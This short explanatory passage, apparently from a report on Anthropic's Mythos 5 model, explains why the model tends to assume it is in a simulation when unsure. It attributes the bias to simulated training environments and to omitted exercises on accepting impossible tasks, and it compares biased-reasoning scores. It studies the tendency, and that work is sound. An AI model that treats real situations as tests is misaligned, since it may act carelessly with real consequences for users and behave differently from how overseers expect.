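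Training may have contributed to the bias. Many training environments are simulations or don't involve the real world, so Anthropic thinks the models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5's final training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.
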